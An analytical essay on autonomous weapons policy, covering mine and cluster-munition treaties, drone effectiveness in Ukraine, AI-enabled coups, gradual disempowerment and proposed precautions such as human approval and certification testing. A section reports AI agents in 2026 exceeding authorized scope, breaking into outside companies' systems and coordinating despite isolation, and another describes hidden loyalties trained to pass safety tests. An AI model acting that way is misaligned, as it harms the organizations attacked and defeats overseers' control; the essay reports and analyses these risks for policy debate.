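Members of the Mine Ban Treaty destroyed more than 55 million landmines, and members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions. The legal trade in antipersonnel mines almost ended. Recorded mine casualties fell by more than half in the Mine Ban Treaty's first fifteen years, before wars in Syria, Yemen, Myanmar and Ukraine pushed them up again.

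The treaties also seem to have influenced countries that did not join them. The United States never joined the mine ban, but over time it stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stockpile, NPR notes. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. It is hard to say how much the treaties contributed, because mines also endanger the army that lays them.

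The influence of the bans on mines and cluster munitions weakened when the weapons seemed useful. The American missiles that hit al-Majalah in Yemen in December 2009 carried cluster bomblets, a year after governments had signed the cluster munitions ban. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. Russia has used both there on a large scale. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the mine treaty.

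An autonomous weapons treaty would be harder to get started than the treaties on mines and cluster bombs. Inspectors can count those weapons and journalists can photograph them, but the same drone may be legal with one version of its software and illegal with another. Campaigners against mines could also show the public thousands of civilians maimed every year, while the best-documented case involving autonomous weapons, in Zaporizhzhia, is still disputed.

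日本時事新聞 raises the problem that Japan would give up weapons its neighbors could keep if it accepted a treaty that China, Russia and North Korea rejected. Finland made the same objection to the mine treaty for years before joining in 2012, and it has now left the treaty.

Supporters can reply that a treaty could still affect companies and allies, as the cluster munitions ban did. Nvidia and Google have far more civilian customers than Textron did and may care more about their reputations. But a treaty the United States had not joined would not change what the Pentagon means by "any lawful use", so American suppliers that accepted that clause could not rely on the treaty to refuse an order.

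## How robot forces could change humanity's future, as argued from 2015 to 2026

Most of the talks in Geneva have concerned single attacks and the risk that a machine will hit the wrong person. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who addressed the CCW meeting in 2015, came to think that campaigners had made a strategic mistake by starting with that risk. He was more afraid of autonomous weapons that work, because anyone who owned enough of them could kill on a scale that used to take an army. Two other arguments have grown stronger since then. One is that robot forces could let a few people seize or keep power without soldiers who might refuse to help. The other is that an AI system with access to weapons could do things that nobody ordered.

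### Killing without operators

Ukraine needs three to six people for each first-person-view drone. At that rate, an attack with 100,000 of them at once would take at least 300,000 people, more than most armies have. Software that finds targets by itself removes this limit, so the size of an attack then depends mainly on how many drones the attacker can buy and launch.

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Stuart Russell describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that carries three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them, though he calls this scenario speculative. He concludes that autonomous weapons would become "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

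By "selective" he meant that an attacker could program a swarm to kill every male aged 12 to 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group, and leave the buildings standing. By "scalable" he meant that the killing could grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing a line as obvious as the first use of a nuclear bomb. It may also be hard to tell who sent a swarm. Russell and the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn discussed this problem in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). A government could not credibly threaten to retaliate without knowing who had attacked it.

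Russell first reached a wide audience with a 2015 comment in the journal *Nature*, which the press covered under headlines such as City AM's *Humans will be at the mercy of US killer robots*. Few officials seemed to follow his argument. He told Crowder (2017) that a very senior Pentagon official had assured him there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rebellious computer in the *Terminator* films, though this was not his concern. He then helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which unknown attackers use tiny quadcopters to kill members of Congress and university students. When Russell presented his case in Geneva that year, the Russian ambassador replied that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

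Russell does not worry about every military robot. He told Breaking Defense that a new M1A2 tank costs around $9 million and that there are "far cheaper ways to flatten a city". He is unimpressed by Ronald Arkin's claim that robots could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, which assumes that armies would use robots in the same places and against the same people as they now use soldiers. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) compares this to assuming that cruise missiles would be used only where spears had been.

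He hoped to persuade governments by appealing to their interests. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons would become a cheap means of mass extermination. President Richard Nixon gave them up in 1969 because he was convinced that they would make the United States less secure. The United States has the world's most expensive military, so it has the least to gain from any weapon that everyone can afford.

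### What millions of drones have done so far

Russia and Ukraine have already built drones in the numbers Russell imagined. In 2025 Russia made around two million first-person-view drones and Ukraine close to three million, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. Ukraine claims to have killed or wounded a little over 400,000 Russian soldiers that year. If drones caused 70% of those casualties and Ukraine used every drone it built, each casualty took about eleven drones.

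That is far from one death per drone, but soldiers at the front hide, spread out and carry jammers, and many of the drones were aimed at vehicles. A crowd in a city would be a much easier target. Russian pilots have attacked civilians in southern Ukraine so often that people call it a "human safari", and a UN inquiry concluded that these attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Better aim did not protect these civilians, because the pilots chose them as targets on a screen, but the number of pilots limited the number of victims.

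The best figures on how often small drones work come from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), by a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian drone team. He recorded that 43% of the team's flights hit the intended target and exploded, or between 20% and 30% if he also counted missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming. A quarter of the drones could not take off. Most flights were aimed at something another weapon had already hit. Each flight cost about $500, while a mortar shell cost less than $100.

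Russell argued that a weapon that works 80% of the time would be good enough for an army, which could send three if it worried about failure. All three would fail less than 1% of the time. With Jajcay's 43%, at least one of three drones would hit about 81% of the time. Both calculations assume that the drones fail independently, but one jammer or a patch of fog can stop all three.

Autonomy would remove some of these causes. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's flights, and interference and jamming by its own side brought down about 6% more. If all of those drones had hit their targets, the success rate would have been 80%, the level Russell thought an army would accept. Some would have missed anyway, so 80% is an upper limit.

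Recent Ukrainian trials suggest that the software is getting close. In September 2026, Brave1, the government's defense technology agency, had drones from seven companies fly two kilometers, lock onto a moving target from more than 500 meters away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Drones from six of the companies hit the target in at least two of three attempts, РБК-Україна reported. According to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*, the target was a lightly armored vehicle. The article also reported that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. A drone that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of reliability. Six passes out of seven fit a typical hit rate of around 80%, though finding the one vehicle in a trial is much easier than finding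 a camouflaged one at the front.

The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that this software does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. That weakness matters a great deal to an army that wants to spare civilians, but much less to someone who wants to kill everybody in a square. Russell's selective version is harder, because no program can reliably tell a person's ethnicity from a camera image, but people who commit genocide have often killed others by mistake and carried on.

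### Can defenses stop a swarm?

Air defenses stop most of the larger drones that Russia and Ukraine fire at each other's cities and factories.

| Drones | Share that got through |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian, against well-defended Russian sites | About 10% |
| Russian, January to March 2025 | 5% |
| Russian, April to June 2025 | About 15% |

The first figure comes from Ukrainian officers whom RUSI interviewed, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. The other two come from Ukraine's air force, according to Petriv's *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn*. Russia's newer jet-powered drones are harder to stop. Ukraine was shooting down 55% of them in September 2026, and Russia planned to spend $12 billion on more, according to Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026).

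These defenses depend on knowing what to guard. According to RUSI, Russia has too many sites to defend them all, and Ukraine has become better at finding the unguarded ones. In peacetime, almost every school, stadium and train station in the world is unguarded. Attackers can also launch from inside the defenses, as Ukraine did in June 2025, when its agents smuggled 117 drones across Russia in trucks and launched them next to air bases, hitting parked bombers. However, the operation took about a year and a half to prepare, and Ukraine's president said each drone had its own pilot.

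Russell's million drones in a container remain a forecast. A standard 40-foot shipping container holds about 67 cubic meters, which would leave each drone the space of a hen's egg. The attack drones in Jajcay's unit were 7 to 12 inches across, and only about 7,000 of the larger ones would fit. Even autonomous drones need people to assemble, charge, arm and launch them and to sort out the faulty ones. Software would cut the workforce for a huge attack from hundreds of thousands of people to perhaps a few thousand, but one person typing a command would not be enough.

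A government could afford a million drones, which at $500 each would cost $500 million, about 1% of the Pentagon's $53.6 billion request. But the United States can already destroy a city with nuclear weapons, so its own drones add little to the number of people it can kill. The Pentagon's purchases matter more for the options they give others. Large orders pay for factories and software that make such weapons cheaper, and smaller buyers can also get the civilian parts that Russia already buys through middlemen.

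Cheap autonomous drones would let a government or militia commit mass killings without needing large numbers of people to take part. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and clubs murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that roughly 200,000 people took part, and organizers had to recruit, threaten and reward them. Needing fewer people to carry out violence would also affect how rulers hold power.

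### Soldiers who refused

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on human security forces restrains a government in two ways. Soldiers and police may overthrow a government, or stand aside while others do, if it treats them too badly or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both restraints by automating much of the work of the police, intelligence services and army.

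History supports the claim that refusal matters, although it doesn't always succeed.

| Place and year | Who refused or stalled | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 | Civil servants and millions of striking workers | A coup government in Berlin collapsed after four days |
| Algeria, 1961 | French conscripts | A revolt by four generals against President de Gaulle failed within days |
| Philippines, 1986 | Marine and air force officers ordered to attack rebel troops | President Marcos fled the country |
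| China, 1989 | The general commanding the 38th Army | Other commanders obeyed, and troops killed at least hundreds of people in Beijing |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Special forces told to storm the Russian parliament | The coup collapsed after three days |
| South Korea, 2024 | Soldiers and police who carried out orders slowly | Parliament voted down martial law within hours |

South Korea is the most relevant case for the United States, because it was a settled democracy with a modern army. President Yoon Suk Yeol sent troops to parliament, where lawmakers climbed fences to get in and vote. When the Constitutional Court later removed him from office, it credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. Unlike those soldiers and police, drones would have fully carried out an order to block the doors.

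In China, one general's refusal made little difference because the leaders found other generals. Soldiers also refuse some orders and obey others. Egypt's army announced in January 2011 that it would not use force against the crowds demanding President Mubarak's resignation. In August 2013, Egyptian security forces killed more than 800 supporters of a president whom the army had removed, according to Human Rights Watch. Rulers have long tried to reduce the chance of refusal by hiring men with no ties to the people they police. Bahrain, whose security forces recruit heavily abroad, crushed protests in 2011 with help from Saudi troops. Using robots instead of such recruits would reduce the chance of refusal further.

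Soldiers' ability to refuse orders protects people mainly because a ruler needs many separate people to cooperate. Suppose a president needs 20 units to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 88%. If the same software controls all 20 units, they will probably all obey or all refuse, and the chance of a refusal falls to 10%. One refusal may not be enough to stop the order, and real units decide less independently than in this example because soldiers watch what others do. This influence can also help the public, since refusals can spread from one unit to the next.

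### How AI could help stage a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses it in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025). The three expect AI to become better than people at most tasks and see three ways in which a small group, or even one person, could then take over a country, including an established democracy.

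The first is open loyalty, in which a head of state replaces soldiers and officials, who might refuse his orders, with AI systems that obey him personally. The second is hidden loyalty, in which someone at an AI company or in the government trains systems to pass every safety test but serve that person when called on. Military robots could carry such software for years before it activated. The third is exclusive access, in which a few insiders keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, hack opponents and manipulate opinion.

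A coup does not need the whole army, so plotters might use robots to seize power without replacing most soldiers. Critics can answer that no army is close to replacing its soldiers, since the American military has about 1.3 million people on active duty and its drones cannot guard a ministry, arrest a judge or search a house. But in *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most coups succeed when plotters convince other officers that they have already won, so that nobody wants to start a hopeless fight. A few thousand robots in the right buildings might be convincing enough, even if most of the army disliked what was happening.

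Robots that could govern a population do not exist yet. Ukraine has gone furthest with armed ground robots. One of its brigades said in July 2025 that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots, but infantry then had to occupy the position. The former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov, who says that drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes, has called for an "Army of Robots" (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). One-way attack drones are especially unsuited to governing, because each can threaten a city's residents only until it is used.

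Robot forces also depend on people to make parts, repair the machines, supply electricity and load the weapons, and any of these workers could refuse. The German strike of 1920 showed that refusal can work, but the strikers needed days to bring down the coup government, while plotters with enough charged and armed machines might seize power in one night. Over months, workers' refusal becomes a much stronger check, unless AI has taken over the factories and repair shops too.

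Governments can also divide command of robots as they now divide command of soldiers. They could require two officials to approve any use inside the country, give different units control software from different suppliers, and keep enough human troops to stop the machines. These measures would deliberately make a robot army less convenient to use, so an administration in a hurry would be tempted to drop them. The Autonomous Warfare Command would put one officer in charge of much of the buying. That may lower prices, but if most drones ran the same control software, a single act of tampering could affect them all.

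Software could even improve on soldiers if engineers trained it to refuse unlawful orders, since fear of a court-martial would not affect it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to obey the law rather than the person in charge. The September 2026 ruling against Anthropic could discourage the Pentagon's suppliers from such training, because the judges counted training a model to refuse tasks as manipulation. Training a model to refuse only plainly illegal orders might avoid that problem. But somebody would still have to decide which orders are illegal, and a careful plotter would avoid giving the machine clearly illegal ones, such as an order to fire on a parliament.

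Jeffrey Ladish, director of the research group Palisade Research, has said that autonomous systems could make coups easier and more frequent, according to Antena 3. It is reasonable to think coups would become easier if robots learn to do soldiers' work on the ground. Whether they would become more frequent is harder to judge, because easier coups would also put leaders on their guard, and a country that trusted nobody with a robot army might build a smaller one.

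### Weaker countries and rebels

Defenders of drones argue nearly the opposite, that cheap weapons give power to the weak. Ukraine has used drones to hold off Russia, which has a much larger economy and population. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research center, calls them an important way of gaining an "asymmetric edge" over Russian forces. A small country that could never afford a fleet of fighter jets can afford many thousands of drones, and a larger neighbor that expects heavy losses may not invade.

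The evidence that drones favor the weaker side is good when a country defends its own ground, but it does not show that they do so in general. Russia has drones too, and Ukraine has depended on foreign money and Chinese parts. In Myanmar, rebels used converted hobby drones effectively against the army that seized power in 2021. The army then bought thousands of drones and jammers, and the rebels lost much of their advantage. In Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*, Justin Bronk of RUSI warns that Western forces should not rely on drones as Ukraine does, given the problems Ukrainian troops have with them.

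Drones that help defend a country can also help its ruler stay in power. Molloy compares one state with another, while Davidson compares a ruler with the citizens. Ordinary citizens have no air defenses, jammers or drone factories. They can win against a government with a weak army, as the early years in Myanmar suggest, but a government with large robot forces and good surveillance would be harder to defeat.

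### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could lose control of its future without anyone plotting it. Governments, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. A state needs taxpayers, clerks, judges and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate them and give them a say. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken.

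Each step would look sensible. A country that kept humans in jobs that AI did faster might fall behind its rivals, especially in war. Officials would rely on AI to draft laws, and police would use it to predict unrest, and crime might well fall. Elections would continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring its citizens, and protests would have less effect on a state that could predict them and did not need the protesters' cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that similar changes in the economy and culture would reinforce this one, and that the loss of human influence could become permanent. They think it could plausibly lead to human extinction if machines eventually competed with people for land and energy and nobody still had the power to object.

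Robot forces are an important part of this story because they could suppress revolution, the last resort of people with no other influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to an oil state, whose rulers can live off oil revenue and need less from their citizens. Studies of oil states can therefore help test the theory. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth is associated with less democracy. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that rising oil income had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on taxpayers. But every oil state, including Norway, has still needed human soldiers and officials.

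*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If AI stalled at a level where robots still needed large human crews, states would still need many of their citizens. There is no sign of a stall so far. Even so, a state may not automate every job it can, and voters can insist that people hold certain posts whatever the cost. That would be easiest before the machines are in place.

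For armed force, the gradual account is still almost entirely a forecast. A few early signs are visible, such as governments automating because they fear their rivals. The Pentagon's January 2026 memo, which puts speed ahead of perfect alignment, reflects the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Agents that went beyond their orders

The third argument is about AI that does something nobody wants, rather than AI that obeys people attempting a coup. The argument relied mostly on theory and laboratory experiments until 2026, when AI companies reported several cases in which their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) went beyond what anyone had authorized.

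In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same summer that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

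All these agents were doing digital work, and none had access to weapons. In the first two cases, the companies had set them hacking tasks. METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them, which is no sign that they wanted to rule anyone. But the attack is evidence that capable agents can treat a boundary as an obstacle to finishing a task, and the same habit would be deadly in a military system. An agent told to destroy as many enemy missile launchers as possible might treat a border, a ceasefire or a rule against striking near hospitals the same way.

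The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An army that took a week to find out that its own machines had attacked someone could be at war by then. The agents also acted in a group, and the refusal of about 500 of them to join in did not prevent the attack, much as one Chinese general's refusal did not save the protesters in Beijing.

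### Could such an agent control weapons?

The software aboard today's drones could not behave like this. An image-matching program does not plan beyond the next video frame, and it cannot message another drone or treat a rule as an obstacle. It can still fail in ordinary ways. One expert told UNN that a drone flying 200 kilometers alone might go wrong and endanger friendly troops or civilians. That would be serious, but it would not be a loss of control over AI in the larger sense. Horowitz's low estimate of the danger from American drone swarms is fair for drones of this kind.

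The risk is greater in the software that plans attacks and assigns targets than in the drones themselves. Maven already includes language models, and if a general-purpose agent ran such software, the drones would not need advanced AI of their own. Engineers also use AI agents to write code, so an agent could affect weapons it never directly controls.

At the scale the Pentagon plans, even rare misbehavior would add up. If an agent exceeded its orders in one task out of 10,000 and the military ran 50,000 such tasks a day, there would be about five cases daily. Nobody knows the true rate, and most cases would be harmless, such as reading a file without permission. Tests can only measure the rate imperfectly, because an agent may behave differently when a real enemy is trying to confuse it.

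An enemy might also be able to make the agent misbehave. Peter Wallich, a former official at Britain's AI Security Institute, said that every leading AI system the institute tested in December 2025 had exploitable gaps in its safeguards, according to Antena 3. He warned that in a military setting such flaws could endanger both soldiers and civilians. An attack of this kind is different from an AI pursuing its own aims, but a commander whose drones turned around would have trouble telling which had happened.

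Most of the practical replies to the coup argument apply here too. Crews can leave drones unarmed, cut the power or disconnect the control software, and an AI system that wanted lasting control would need robots that could build and repair other robots. Such robots are still a forecast, and perhaps a distant one, but the case for worry does not depend entirely on them. A single unauthorized strike on a nuclear-armed country could do enormous harm before anyone shut the system down.

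AI agents sometimes exceed their orders, and militaries are putting language models into the systems they use to plan strikes. The claim that commanders will let such agents direct weapons without approving the targets is a forecast, although jamming and the speed of drone attacks push commanders in that direction. The least supported claim is that an AI system would deliberately use weapons to keep people from regaining control, and researchers disagree strongly about it.

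A coup could make that last step easier. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a plotter who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it, because he could not easily use people to control it at the same time. Plotters would have removed the soldiers, officials and engineers most likely to object to an illegal order, and these are largely the same people who would notice if the machines stopped obeying the plotters.

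## What extreme caution would require, and what it would cost

Researchers disagree about how likely accidental wars, robot coups and disobedient AI are. The case for extreme caution holds even if they are all unlikely, because nobody could undo them. A government that delays a weapon for two years can still build it later, but nobody can take back a nuclear exchange, and citizens may never remove a ruler whose army cannot refuse orders. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument about building on wild land. If a decision is permanent and its effects are uncertain, waiting has value because people may learn something before they decide.

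Extreme caution would require the military to treat an autonomous weapon as unsafe until someone had shown it was safe, whereas it now tends to field new equipment and fix it later.

Whether rushing or delay is worse depends on guesses about probability. Suppose that rushing adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people, while delay adds a 1 in 100 chance of a war that kills one million. On average, rushing would then kill 100,000 people and delay would kill 10,000. But if the chance of disaster is only 1 in 100,000, rushing would kill 1,000 on average, and delay would be the worse choice. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A lost war is also hard to undo, which is the starting point for people who want the Pentagon to move quickly.

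### The case for speed

People who oppose delay give China as their main reason. David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan write in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) that China is building AI into its command, targeting and coordination, and that its military has published doctrine on corrupting an enemy's AI. American drones in the Pacific are meant to deter an invasion of Taiwan by convincing Chinese leaders that it would fail, so the drones have to be in place before an invasion begins. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, warns that delay would leave the United States with "an expensive, manned fleet in an age of attritable, intelligent swarms" ("attritable" means cheap enough to lose).

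Petraeus and Flanagan also argue that, because of jamming and speed, "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". Petraeus told РБК-Україна in September that in air defense a person will watch the whole picture and give directions, but everything will happen very fast. Allies feel the same pressure. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), Japan's defense ministry studied the Iran war and concluded that its forces must not fall behind the speed of American decisions.

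The last part of the case is that robots can save soldiers' lives. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv attacked Russian positions with machines alone. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defenses while drones bombed them, and infantry took the ground afterwards. No soldier was exposed in the first assault. But people steered every machine, so the attack is good evidence for using robots but not for letting them choose targets. Several of the precautions below would have allowed the attack.

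### A person approves each attack

The strictest precaution would require a person to approve every attack shortly before it happens. That person could notice a mistake, hold fire during a border clash, refuse an illegal order or stop an AI system that was exceeding its instructions. Requiring approval would do little to reduce a government's temptation to start wars in which it would lose no soldiers, since Predator drone crews approved every shot.

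Approving attacks takes far fewer people than flying drones. If an officer needs 30 seconds for each target, 250 officers could approve 1,000 attacks in two minutes. Ukraine's current method would need 3,000 to 6,000 people for 1,000 drones. The UK Defence Journal reports that Petraeus has argued unmanned formations could grow dramatically if each machine no longer needed its own pilot. Much of that growth would still be possible if people approved the targets but didn't fly the drones. However, 30 seconds may be too short to check a target properly.

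A rule requiring a person to approve every target would make drones more vulnerable to jamming. A drone that lost its link before anyone had approved a target would have to circle, turn back or crash, so a strong enough jammer would protect moving targets. Drones could still attack fixed coordinates, follow a target that a pilot had already marked or receive commands through a fiber-optic cable. A ship's crew also cannot approve each shot at a salvo of missiles, so any workable version of the rule would exempt weapons like the Phalanx that only shoot down incoming missiles and drones.

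Human approval does not guarantee a correct decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes commanding an Army Ranger platoon in a 27-hour firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

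Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by comparing the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He still wants a person to decide in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, but he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His own story fits his conclusion poorly, because the human judgment he defends failed. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who sees accurately and thinks rationally. In a reply, Marta Bo (2025) disputes the opposite assumption, that machines will aim far more accurately than people.

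No comparative trial has settled the question of accuracy, but accuracy is only one reason to keep a person in charge. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it, and a person who expects to say that has a reason to hesitate. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, would assign that responsibility earlier. He urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole process, from planning onward, instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. This would be much less of a handicap in combat than having a person approve each attack, but it would also remove the last chance to stop one.

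Outsiders could rarely check compliance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that people will always make the final decision on what to strike and when, according to Mondo's *Jezivo upozorenje bivšeg šefa CIA*. Directive 3000.09 does not require this, and wreckage seldom shows whether a person made the decision. If a drone has no antenna or cable, no one could have approved its strike after launch, but the presence of an antenna doesn't prove that anyone was watching.

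### Limits on area, time and target

Petraeus and Flanagan prefer to have commanders set limits in advance, giving the machines a geographic boundary, a time limit, a list of permitted targets and conditions for breaking off. Drones might be free to attack armored vehicles in one corridor, for example, but need human confirmation within 500 meters of a hospital or school. Such limits reduce mistakes, and can also slow an accidental war if the target list leaves out ships, launchers and bases across a border.

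The 500-meter rule would restrict almost nothing in open farmland but much of a city. If schools and hospitals were scattered at random through a city, one per square kilometer, the rule would cover about 54% of it. At two per square kilometer it would cover 79%, which would come close to requiring approval of each attack. Time limits matter too, because a tank moving at 30 kilometers an hour can go from the center of a circle with a 5-kilometer radius to its edge in ten minutes. The rule also needs an accurate map, and the American target database still listed the school in Minab as a military site.

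A fight over Taiwan should suit these limits better than a war in a city, because warships are large and few civilians are at sea. But China has practiced moving troops on civilian ferries. A drone ordered to attack only warships would ignore part of an invasion fleet, and one that could also attack ferries might sink a ship full of civilians.

In Axios' 2019 article *Automated weapons could be the next frontier in global war*, Petraeus said "we might be doomed" if technology started "making big decisions on its own". In 2026, he and Flanagan still want people to decide when to escalate and whether a strike serves political aims, and machines to carry out those decisions. But small decisions can add up to a big one, and they warn that two sides' machines could escalate within minutes to an exchange that no commander had authorized. Petraeus also expects armies to have AI staff officers within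 about four years, Mondo reports. If those programs drafted the machines' limits, a commander might do little more than approve them.

Outsiders could check whether an army kept to limits on where and when its weapons may strike more easily than whether a person approved each strike. If the army published the area and hours of an operation afterwards, any strike outside them would prove a breach. Armies would resist publishing these limits, because the boundaries would show an enemy where it is safe to drive.

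### No autonomous attacks on people

A ban on weapons that select people as targets, which the Red Cross also wants, would most directly address the risks of cheap mass killing and of a ruler turning robots on a crowd. It would still allow drones to attack tanks, radars and other drones.

The ban would mainly hurt armies short of infantry. Suppose 20 soldiers hold a trench at night, jamming has grounded their radio-controlled drones, and 100 enemy soldiers are approaching. A gun that fired by itself at anyone in front of the trench might save them, but the ban would forbid it. They would still have machine guns, artillery and piloted drones on cables. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking American officer, accepted some such disadvantage in 2017, when he warned senators that robots in war could endanger human lives, as Common Dreams (2017) reported.

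A ban is also simple enough to last, while more detailed rules can age quickly. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warns that aging is a major problem for any ban based on the current state of technology. If the only objection to robots that hunt soldiers were that they cannot recognize surrender, better software would remove it. But better software would strengthen the objection based on mass killing, because it makes such killing easier.

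A ban would be very hard to verify, because a weapon designed to avoid people needs software that recognizes them, and an engineer could quickly change that software to target them. Ukrainian specialists could read the target list in the Russian drones from Zaporizhzhia only because nobody had encrypted it. Programs that detect people in video are free to download, so a ban would restrain armies and large manufacturers much more than terrorists.

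### Proof by testing

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the engineer and former Navy fighter pilot Missy Cummings proposed that people certify that a weapon works before anyone uses it. She thought this would be more useful than arguing about control over each use. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, and blames the design rather than the operator when software breaks in unfamiliar conditions.

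Certification needs a number. Suppose the Army wants to show that a drone attacks the wrong thing less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, each trial would go well with a probability of 0.999, and *n* trials in a row would go well with a probability of 0.999ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the drone is better than that, the Army needs enough perfect trials that such a run would happen less than 5% of the time:

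0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That means 2,995 trials without a single failure. One failure would raise the number to about 4,700. Stricter standards quickly become much more demanding.

| Failure rate to rule out | Perfect trials needed | Cost at $5,000 a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $145,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $15 million |
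| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $150 million |

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Testers could reuse drones that break off before impact, and $15 million is about 0.03% of the $54.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for its autonomous warfare group. But Petraeus and Flanagan write that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks. At that pace, testers would have to run more than 200 trials every day to finish 3,000 before the next version.

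Each software update may void the test result, because nobody can be sure that a change made to recognize one kind of truck has not altered how the software treats another. Engineers can choose to rerun only the trials that a change seems likely to affect, but they are then relying on their judgment about which trials those are, not on proof. An enemy can also void the result by changing tactics. If soldiers start traveling in civilian vans, a drone that passed 3,000 trials against army trucks has not been tested for the new situation. Simulations can add millions of trials, but only of tactics that somebody thought to include.

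The standard would also reject good weapons. A drone that fails once in 2,000 uses fails half as often as the Army's requirement allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. A drone that just meets the standard could still hit the wrong thing about 1,000 times in a million attacks.

A sensible compromise would require more testing of weapons that could do more harm. A gun that shoots down drones over an empty sea might need 300 successful trials, while a drone that hunts vehicles in a city might need 30,000, which in practice would keep it out of cities. Similarly, *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, argues that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee what a weapon will do, which depends on where they use it, but does not require the weapon itself to understand anything. The Carnegie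 Endowment wants the Pentagon to modernize testing, with teams that attack its own systems, and warns that severely weakening testing could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using AI. The Pentagon has instead been shortening its reviews, at least for weapons against drones.

Testing reduces friendly fire and attacks on the wrong people, but it is nearly useless against a hidden loyalty designed to pass tests. Outside auditors could check the testing fairly well if they chose the scenarios and saw every result, including abandoned runs. Otherwise, a developer could repeat a test until it produced 2,995 good trials.

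### Dividing control of robot forces

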